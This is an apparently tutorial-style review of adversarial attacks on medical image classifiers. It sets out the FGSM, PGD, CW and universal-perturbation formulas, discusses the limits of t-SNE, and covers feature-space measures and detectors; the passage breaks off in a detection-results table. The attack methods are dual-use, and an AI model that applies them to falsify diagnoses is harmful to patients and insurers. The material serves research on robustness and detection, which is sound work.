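# How adversarial perturbations change internal feature representations of medical image classifiers

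## Classifiers, their features and the attacks

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes a scan or photograph and outputs a diagnosis from a fixed list. Developers usually start with a network already trained to sort everyday photographs, typically from the large ImageNet collection, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on medical images. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, calculated to make the network output the wrong diagnosis. Researchers first studied such attacks on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. In an early warning for medicine, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that the money at stake in diagnoses and insurance claims made health care a plausible place for real attacks, though nobody had yet found a sophisticated one there.

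The network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, called features, between the pixels and the diagnosis. A perturbation can flip the diagnosis only by changing these features, and their new values affect whether anyone can detect the attack.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) trained several networks to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", using 1,800 X-rays, half from each class. They resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels, so each network receives an X-ray as a list of 89,401 grey values, which can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

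Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (the biases), and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network (CNN), the early layers slide small filters across the image to detect edges and textures. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other through a mechanism called attention. In both, the numbers gradually become less related to particular pixels and more related to the diagnosis as they pass through the layers.

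The penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, outputs the feature vector $z$. In Inception V3, the CNN that Hirano and colleagues used most, $z$ has 2,048 entries. The network learns to compute whatever values help separate the classes, and no entry has a preassigned meaning such as "fluid in the left lung".

The final layer then gives each class $k$ a raw score, its logit, by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a bias. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

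$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia gets a logit of 3.1 for "pneumonia" and 0.4 for "normal". Softmax gives pneumonia a probability of 0.94. Only the gap between the logits, 2.7, matters here, since adding the same amount to both would leave the probabilities alone. That gap is the margin $m$, and with two classes it determines everything:

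$$m = (w_P - w_N) \cdot z + (b_P - b_N), \qquad p_P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

So although the network describes the X-ray with 2,048 numbers, the diagnosis depends on one weighted sum of them. (The letter $z$ is a trap for anyone who goes on to the literature. Both Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, use it for the logits.)

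### The attack as a search

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. For the X-ray above it is about 0.07. If the network gave pneumonia a probability of 0.02, it would be about 4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down over many images. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts one image to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a search over every perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set:

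$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ means the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. An ordinary image file stores 256 grey levels per pixel, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level up or down. Papers that keep pixels on a 0 to 255 scale write the same budget as 1, which causes some confusion when comparing them. Other attacks limit the Euclidean size of the change ($L_2$) or the number of altered pixels ($L_0$). Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three, noted that none is a perfect measure of how similar images look to people.

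Papers often don't address whether very small perturbations survive when the attacked image is saved. Saving to an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each pixel to the nearest grey level, which removes any change below half a level (about 0.002 of the pixel range). In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) ran many of their attacks at budgets between 0.00025 and 0.0015. If those are fractions of the pixel range, the attacks can still probe the network while the image stays in memory at higher precision, but nobody could deliver them through such a file.

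### FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW

Four methods of searching for adversarial perturbations recur throughout the medical literature. All four use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$, which measures how fast the loss would change if each individual pixel got slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient in a single backward pass.

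The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

FGSM works because many tiny effects add up. If the margin were a weighted sum of the 89,401 pixels, with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 on each, FGSM at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ would move every pixel against the sign of its weight and lower the margin by 89,401 × 0.01 / 255, or about 3.5. The X-ray's margin would drop from 2.7 to −0.8, and its probability of pneumonia from 0.94 to 0.31. Random noise of the same size would typically move the margin by only about 0.01, which is 299 times less (the square root of the number of pixels), because the positive and negative changes mostly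 cancel.

Although real networks are not plain weighted sums, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for FGSM to work, because engineers favour near-linear components, which are easier to train. For a truly linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network, it makes a good guess from a single gradient, which may change direction before the image has moved the full distance.

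The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. That is the basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right), \qquad x^0 = x$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping brings any pixel back within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed pixels by one grey level per step and took ten steps for a budget of eight levels. Ma and colleagues print the formula without the clipping and allow any step size from $\varepsilon/T$ to $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, so the formula as printed can exceed the budget.

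Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as BIM, and with a per-pixel limit its projection step amounts to clipping. The version that Ma and colleagues and most others use differs from BIM by starting from the image plus random noise within the budget.

$$x^0 = x + u, \quad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

The random start helps when the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the rest of the allowed region. It also lets an attacker run the search several times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image, the resulting perturbations were far apart, often nearly at right angles, but had very similar losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be, and it has been the default test since. For studies of features, the finding also means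 that the perturbation can't be identified from the loss it reaches.

Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) drops the cross-entropy loss and works on the logits. The original version looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{k \ne t} s_k(x') - s_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The term $f$ is positive while some other class has a higher logit than $t$. Reducing $f$ makes $t$'s logit the highest and then increases its margin over the next highest until that margin reaches $\kappa$, the confidence setting. After that $f$ stays constant, and the attack only minimizes the size of the perturbation. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two goals, and Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. With $\kappa = 0$ the image only has to cross the boundary between diagnoses, while a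 large $\kappa$ requires an image well inside the wrong class.

The objective uses logits because softmax is almost flat when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, so objectives built on probabilities hardly react to small changes in the image. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the gradient of such an objective averaged about a millionth at the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial one, which makes it very hard to pick a single $c$ that works along the whole path between them. The logits changed almost linearly along that path.

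Medical studies often use a different version, with a per-pixel budget. Mądry and colleagues put the CW objective inside the PGD loop, and Ma and colleagues write the result as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \hat f(x^t))\right), \qquad \hat f = \max\left(s_y - \max_{k \ne y} s_k,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping step. For the pneumonia classifier, this is much closer to PGD than the different name suggests. With only two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends on the image through the margin alone, so its gradient and the gradient of the margin point in exactly opposite directions. PGD climbs one and CW descends the other, and since both use only signs, from the same starting point they take identical steps. The one difference is that CW stops once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, and PGD keeps going. With three or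 more classes the paths do separate, because cross-entropy pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its current probability, whereas CW pushes up only the strongest rival.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong diagnosis, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. To make an iterative attack targeted, the attacker steps down the loss for the target class instead of up the loss for the true class. The two goals are the same when classifying "pneumonia" against "normal", because there is only one wrong answer. They differ on tasks with more classes, such as the seven-way classification of skin lesions that Hirano and colleagues used, where an attacker might want a melanoma classified specifically as a harmless mole.

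In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker has no such access and either estimates the gradients from the network's outputs or develops the attack on a substitute network, because such attacks often also work on the original network. A good substitute may be easier to find in medicine. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that nearly all of the most successful medical classifiers were fine-tuned versions of the same few public networks, so an attacker could guess the starting point.

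All the attacks so far compute a fresh perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that flips the diagnosis on most images when added to any of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a vector $v$ that satisfies two conditions, where $C(x)$ is the class the network outputs:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad P\left(C(x+v) \ne C(x)\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

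Here $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern, and $\delta$ is the tolerated share of failures (not the perturbation $\delta$ above). Their algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current pattern fails on one, the algorithm adds the smallest extra push that takes that image over the boundary, then shrinks the pattern back to the permitted size. Hirano and colleagues replaced that push with an FGSM step, which takes less computation and also let them target a chosen class. Once the pattern exists, attacking a new patient's scan takes one addition. The size limits tend to be larger, though. For chest X-rays, Hirano and colleagues allowed 4% of the average image's size, which under a per-pixel limit is about ten grey levels.

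### The images

Medical images differ from everyday photographs in how standard they are. Clinics fix the positioning and exposure in advance, so, as Finlayson, Chung and colleagues noted, a perturbation does not have to survive changes of lighting or angle the way one aimed at a self-driving car would. Five kinds turn up repeatedly:

- Retinal photographs show the back of the eye. The usual task is to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, that is bad enough to refer. Hirano and colleagues used optical coherence tomography instead, which produces grey cross-sections of the retina and looks nothing like a photograph.
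- Chest X-rays are greyscale, and the labels range from pneumonia to pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) to a general "no finding".
- Skin photographs, mostly close-ups through a magnifying dermatoscope, serve to tell melanoma from benign moles. The best-known medical attack image is one of these, a benign mole that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues turned from over 99% "benign" to 100% "malignant".
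- Tissue slides are scans of stained tissue under a microscope. They are so large that researchers cut them into tiles, and the tasks include telling apart subtypes of kidney or stomach cancer.
- MedMNIST is a collection of many medical image sets that its makers shrank to a common size, originally 28 by 28 pixels. With 784 pixels to add up rather than 89,401, the same budget moves a weighted sum 114 times less, other things being equal, so a budget that is large for a full-size X-ray may be modest here.

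### What accuracy leaves out

Papers usually report the damage from an attack as accuracy, the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. Accuracy reflects how many images crossed the decision boundary, but not where they ended up in feature space.

The last layer of the pneumonia classifier maps the 2,048 features in $z$ to two logits. Any change to $z$ perpendicular to both weight vectors, $w_P$ and $w_N$, leaves the logits unchanged, and there are at least 2,046 independent directions for such a change. Two attacked X-rays can therefore both be classified as "normal" with a probability of 0.98, and count the same toward accuracy, even if one has features much like those of a healthy chest and the other has features unlike any clean X-ray.

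Nothing in the attacks above settles which of these happens. Differentiate the loss with respect to the features rather than the pixels, and the result is

$$\nabla_z L = -(1 - p_P)(w_P - w_N)$$

which asks for movement along a single line in feature space. The attacker, however, can only change pixels, and a pixel change that moves $z$ along that line will generally move it sideways too, by an amount that depends on all the layers in between. No term in the objective rewards or punishes the sideways part.

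The features of an image that is still diagnosed correctly can also move a long way, and the size of the change to the image does not show how far they have moved. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) compared skin photographs carrying random noise with attacked ones, matched for similarity to the originals. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the noisy images stayed near the clean ones, while the attacked images moved towards other classes.

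## How a shift in features is measured and drawn

A feature vector with 2,048 entries has too many dimensions to plot directly, so researchers usually compress each vector to two numbers, often with a method called t-SNE, and plot those to show where attacked images end up. They can also compute the shift on the full vectors, which avoids the compression but doesn't produce a picture.

### How t-SNE makes its map

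t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, places points on a plane so that near neighbours in feature space stay near neighbours. It makes no attempt to reproduce the distances. For each image $i$ with features $z_i$, it centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on $z_i$ and gives every other image $j$ a probability that falls with distance:

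$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|z_i - z_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\|z_i - z_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

t-SNE chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each image to match a perplexity set by the user. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy (in bits) of image $i$'s probabilities, and is roughly a count of the image's neighbours. If 30 images share the probability equally, the perplexity is 30. Suppose an image has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 3. With $\sigma = 1$, the nearer one gets 98% of the probability and the perplexity is about 1.1. With $\sigma = 3$, the split is 61% to 39% and the perplexity is about 1.95. Because every image must have the same perplexity, the bell curves are narrow where images are dense and wide where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as typical perplexities.

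Next, t-SNE averages the two directions, with $n$ the number of images:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging is meant to handle outliers. If t-SNE instead used one bell width for all pairs, an image far from all the others would have tiny probabilities with them, and its place on the map would hardly affect the fit. With the averaging, each image's probabilities sum to more than $1/2n$, however remote it is, which matters a great deal for attacked images.

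Each image also has a position $r_i$ on the plane. t-SNE turns the distances there into probabilities with a Student-t curve, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|r_i - r_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1 + \|r_k - r_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE uses the slowly falling Student-t curve because a plane doesn't have room to place most moderately distant neighbours at the right distance. Ten dimensions can hold 11 points that are all equally far apart, but a plane can hold only three. The Student-t curve lets t-SNE put these neighbours further away. Before normalisation, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the Gaussian $\exp(-d^2)$ and about 10 under the Student-t curve. Some of the white space in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the choice of curve.

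The algorithm then moves the positions to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial r_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(r_i - r_j)(1 + \|r_i - r_j\|^2)^{-1}$$

The gradient pulls together pairs that are too far apart on the plane and pushes apart pairs that are too close. The divergence heavily penalizes placing close neighbours far apart, but only lightly penalizes placing distant images side by side. The search can also produce different layouts from different starting positions. To reduce this problem, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 during the first 50 steps, which tightens natural clusters and leaves them room to move past one another.

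t-SNE works very well for finding neighbours. In one test, a variant of t-SNE mapped 6,000 handwritten digits to two dimensions, using the class labels only to colour the points. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% on the map, against 5.75% on the original 784 pixels.

The main alternatives are principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP. PCA finds the directions along which the features vary most and plots each image's position along the top two. This is a projection, so a distance on the plot can never exceed the true distance. A gap between clean and attacked images on a PCA plot is therefore real, but images that overlap may still differ along a direction that PCA dropped. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by leading developers of these methods, reports that the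 top two directions accounted for 49% of the variance in a set of mouse brain cells and under 7% in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. UMAP is closer to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network on the plane. It attracts neighbours more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters are more compact.

### Reading a plot of clean and attacked features

Clean and attacked images have to be mapped in the same t-SNE run to be compared. t-SNE adjusts the positions of the points it is given and doesn't learn a function for placing new ones (Poličar, Stražar and Zupan, *openTSNE*, 2024). If the two sets are mapped in separate runs, their layouts aren't aligned, and a cluster may appear to have moved only because the runs started from different initial positions.

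Their software can also freeze a finished map and place new points on it, such as attacked images. Each new point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 over the frozen points alone, so an attacked image unlike any clean one still lands beside the clean images nearest to it, however far away they are. This makes a frozen map of clean images poorly suited to finding outliers.

Even in a joint run, the axes have no meaning. Rotating the map leaves every distance on it unchanged, so the fit is equally good, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend deleting the tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1". Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are also unreliable. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. They also tested three clusters, with one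 pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this layout well with 50 points per cluster, but none of the perplexities they tried did so with 200. When they ran t-SNE on 500 points of pure noise at a perplexity of 2, the plot appeared to contain pronounced clusters.

More recent theory makes the case against gaps much stronger. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. The argument is short. Add a constant $c$ to the squared distance between every pair of images, and each term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ picks up the same factor:

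$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and every map that t-SNE could produce from them therefore stay the same.

Suppose images in the same cluster are 1 apart and images in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes those distances 10.05 and 10.44, so images in different clusters are now only 4% further apart than images in the same cluster. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation that is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 for no separation, falls from 0.67 to 0.04. The t-SNE plot is the same for both sets of distances. When Bergam and colleagues built a counterpart of this kind for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, the two t-SNE plots were very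 hard to tell apart. The UMAP plots were also similar, although the clusters changed places.

t-SNE can filter out random noise spread over many feature directions because the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This makes it useful for finding faint clusters but bad for judging how far an attack moved the features. A plot can show clean and attacked images as two well-separated clusters even when their features differ by only a few percent.

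With outliers, t-SNE errs in the opposite direction and understates how far they lie from the other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points. They proved that no finished t-SNE map of a large dataset can show a ratio above about 3.3, however extreme the outlier really is, and in practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. This happens because the averaging step gives every image a total probability of at least $1/2n$, which always pulls it towards the rest. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the normal transactions, while PCA kept most of them apart.

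Some added points can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them neatly. After they added one point at the overall average, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the points are all about equally far from one another but closer to the average, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of them. Attacked images whose features move toward the average could plausibly have the same effect on a joint plot of clean and attacked images, making the clean clusters look damaged even though no clean feature had changed.

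Other researchers are more lenient about outliers. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such plots. Based on earlier comparisons, including user studies, they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for spotting neighbours, clusters and outliers. The proof limits only how extreme an outlier can look, so a mild one may still show up, but for strongly shifted images the proof and the fraud example seem the better guide. Jeon and colleagues agree that the plots are unsuitable for judging distances or how well classes separate. They note that people commonly use them to judge separation when explaining how a classifier tells its classes apart, which is how a plot of clean and attacked features is used.

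A t-SNE plot can suggest which images are neighbours in feature space. If attacked pneumonia X-rays land inside the "normal" cluster at several perplexities and in repeated runs, their nearest neighbours are probably healthy chests, though the attacked images may also be outliers that t-SNE has pulled in. If the attacked images form a separate cluster, they are probably closer to one another than to the clean images, but the plot doesn't show by how much. Counting neighbours in the full feature space settles whether either interpretation is right, and de Bodt and colleagues advise this kind of independent check for anything first noticed on a plot.

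### An overlap score for each layer

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) tried to replace visual inspection of such plots with a numerical score for each layer of a network. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes, and two CNNs with no defences. One, WRN-28-10, was designed by hand, and the other was found by an automated evolutionary search called DENSER.

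In one study, researchers made a t-SNE map of the clean and attacked images together for each layer, with a perplexity of 50 and starting positions from PCA. For each clean image, they measured the distance on the map to the nearest clean image of a different class. If the attacked version was closer to the clean image than that, the pair counted as overlapping. The score is the share of pairs that overlap, from 0 to 1, so a lower score means that more attacked images moved at least as far as the nearest other class.

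The attacks were variants of PGD with an automatic step size. With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel or an $L_2$ size of 0.5, they cut accuracy on both networks from about 94% to almost zero. In both networks the score stayed close to 1 through the first layers and ended near 0. In WRN-28-10 it fell sharply in the last of three groups of layers. DENSER's score took longer to fall under the $L_2$ attack, reaching zero only at the end. Under the per-pixel attack, it dropped sharply at an early layer, recovered to almost 1, then fell to zero and stayed there.

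The general pattern of a small early shift and a large late one is what one would expect from an attack that adds up many tiny effects. The details are harder to trust. Each layer has its own map, and the score measures the shift on that map relative to a distance between classes, which t-SNE distorts. DENSER's dip and recovery could come from the network or from chance in a single map, and the score can't distinguish the two. Valentim and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each network, and they failed to reproduce the WRN-28-10 results when they retrained it. The score's definition doesn't require a map, so one could compute it directly on the features.

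### Measures on the features themselves

Write $z_i$ for the clean features of image $i$ and $z_i'$ for its features after the attack. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two vectors:

$$\cos(z_i, z_i') = \frac{z_i \cdot z_i'}{\|z_i\| \, \|z_i'\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two feature vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. In many networks the features can't be negative, so two unrelated images often have a fairly high cosine similarity. A value of 0.9 between a clean image and its attacked version is therefore hard to interpret without the typical value for two different clean images.

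Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) used three other measures in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, which compares adversarially trained networks. Normalised displacement is the average distance that the attack moved an image, divided by the median distance between two clean images:

$$d_{norm} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|z_i - z_i'\|}{\mathrm{median}_{i \ne j} \|z_i - z_j\|}$$

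The division matters because one network's features may simply be ten times larger than another's.

Neighbour recovery, $R_k$, is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the $k$ clean images nearest to them. Ismalej and colleagues used $k = 10$ with 1,000 test images. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) ignores which attacked image came from which clean one and compares the two sets as clouds of points:

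$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(z_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(z_i', z_j') - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(z_i, z_j')$$

Here $K(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\|u - v\|^2)$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones, and $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the squared median distance in the pooled set. If the clouds coincide, the three terms cancel. With a finite sample, the value is above zero even when there is no systematic shift, so it needs a permutation test. The test shuffles the labels "clean" and "attacked" many times and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the real one.

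Three images with two features each are enough to try these out:

| Image | Clean | Attacked | Distance moved | Nearest clean point after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | A |
| B | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 2 | B |
| C | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 3 | A |

The images moved by 2 on average. The distances between the clean points are 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 4, so the normalised displacement is 2/4 = 0.5. With one nearest neighbour, A and B are recovered but C is not, so the recovery rate is 2/3. With two neighbours, all three are recovered. Recovery rates are therefore comparable only at the same $k$ and with similar numbers of clean images.

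Cosine similarity is 0.89 for B but undefined for A and C, because A starts at the origin, C ends there, and a vector of length zero has no direction. Unlike distances, cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies in feature space.

The squared MMD is 0.16, the smallest value that any of the ten ways to split these six points into two groups of three can give, so the permutation test returns a p-value of 1 and provides no evidence of a shift. If A moved to B's place, B to C's and C to A's, the MMD would be exactly zero, even though the normalised displacement would be 1 and the recovery with one neighbour zero. A measure that compares only the clean and attacked clouds can therefore miss an attack that swaps the features of two diagnoses.

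High dimensions also affect recovery, because distances between feature vectors with many entries tend to be similar. Suppose all the clean images were exactly $D$ apart and the attack moved each one by less than $D/2$. Every attacked image would still be closest to its own clean version, so recovery would be perfect. But the attack could have flipped every diagnosis, since the diagnosis depends on movement along one line.

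It also matters whether researchers compute the measures on the raw features or on a map of them. Ismalej and colleagues based their main results on a three-dimensional map, made with a method related to t-SNE, and reported the values for the raw features separately. De Bodt and colleagues warn against running further analysis on two-dimensional maps. Their warning seems to apply to three-dimensional maps too, so the values for the raw features are preferable.

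Even on raw features, displacement and neighbour recovery can mislead about the kind of shift. In the table, C moved by 3 and landed exactly on A. If it had moved by 3 the other way, to (0, 6), its displacement would have been the same, but it would have landed in empty space. Its nearest clean point would still have been C, so neighbour recovery would have counted it as a success. The distance from the attacked point to the nearest clean point separates the two cases, since it is 0 for the move onto A and 3 for the move into empty space. If that distance is small, the diagnosis of the nearby clean images shows which class's features the attacked image has taken on.

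## The view that attacked images become outliers

According to one view, an attack that makes a network classify a pneumonia X-ray as "normal" also gives the X-ray features that clean X-rays rarely or never have, whether the chest is healthy or not. The attack changes the weighted sum of features that decides the diagnosis, but it also pushes the rest of the feature vector into a region with no clean images. If that's right, a detector could flag attacked images from their features alone, without knowing the correct diagnosis. The founding result for medical images came from a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues, later published in *Pattern Recognition*.

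### The founding experiment

Ma and colleagues took ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN pre-trained on ImageNet, and replaced its top with a 128-unit layer, which gives each image a feature vector with 128 entries, and a final layer that outputs the class scores. They fine-tuned the network separately for three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy severe enough to refer in retinal photographs, distinguishing pneumothorax from "no finding" in chest X-rays, and distinguishing malignant from benign lesions in skin photographs.

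The four attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and the per-pixel version of CW, all white-box and untargeted. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the three iterative attacks cut accuracy to below 0.5% on every task. FGSM was almost as effective on retinal and chest images but left accuracy at 30% on skin images. For the feature comparison, Ma and colleagues attacked held-out images that the network had classified correctly and recorded the features of both the original and attacked versions.

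They then drew a t-SNE plot for each of the twelve combinations of task and attack. In every plot, the clean and attacked images form separate groups, which Ma and colleagues describe as almost linearly separable. Because t-SNE exaggerates gaps, the plots can't show how far the attacked images moved. Detectors provide better evidence because they work on the features directly and were tested on images not used in their training.

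### Three scores for an unusual feature vector

The simplest detector learns to tell clean images from attacked ones directly from the 128 features. Ma and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Other detectors first reduce the features to a score for how unusual they are.

Kernel density, from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measures how crowded the neighbourhood of an image is. The score compares the image with the set $X_k$ of clean training images from class $k$, where $k$ is the class that the network outputs:

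$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at a distance of half the bandwidth $\sigma$ adds 0.78 to the sum, and one at three bandwidths adds 0.0001. An image with few close neighbours in its supposed class therefore scores near zero. The formula printed by Ma and colleagues lacks the minus sign, which would make the score grow with distance. Feinman and colleagues include the sign, and warn that too small a bandwidth leaves gaps between the training images, while too large a bandwidth smooths away the structure.

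Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one looks further out. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, so the dimension is 2. In a solid block it gives eight times as many, so the dimension is 3. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, an earlier paper with the same first author, estimated it from the distances $r_1$ to $r_n$ between an image and its $n$ nearest clean neighbours:

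$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated dimensionality is 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is 26. An image far outside a cloud of clean images gets a high estimate because all the clean images are about equally far from it. Dimensionality can pick up differences that density misses. In one illustration by Ma, Li and colleagues, a normal and an adversarial point both had a kernel density of 0.92, but the normal point's dimensionality was 1.53 and the adversarial point's was 4.36. The researchers built a detector by estimating dimensionality at every layer and combining the results with logistic regression, a weighted sum learned from examples.

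The Mahalanobis distance came from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They computed the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class from clean training images, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages:

$$D(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

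The inverse matrix rescales each direction by how much clean images vary along it. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another. Moving an image by 1 along the first adds 0.25 to $D$, and moving it by 1 along the second adds 100. This makes $D$ well suited to detecting the sideways movement that an attack can cause, because a small sideways push may barely change ordinary distances and still be far outside the normal range for that direction.

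### Detection scores

Ma and colleagues trained separate detectors on the deep features, on kernel density and on LID for each task and attack. They didn't use the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives each detector's AUC in percent.

| Images | Detector input | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina | Deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Retina | Kernel density | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
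| Retina | LID | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| Chest X-ray | Deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 99.29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
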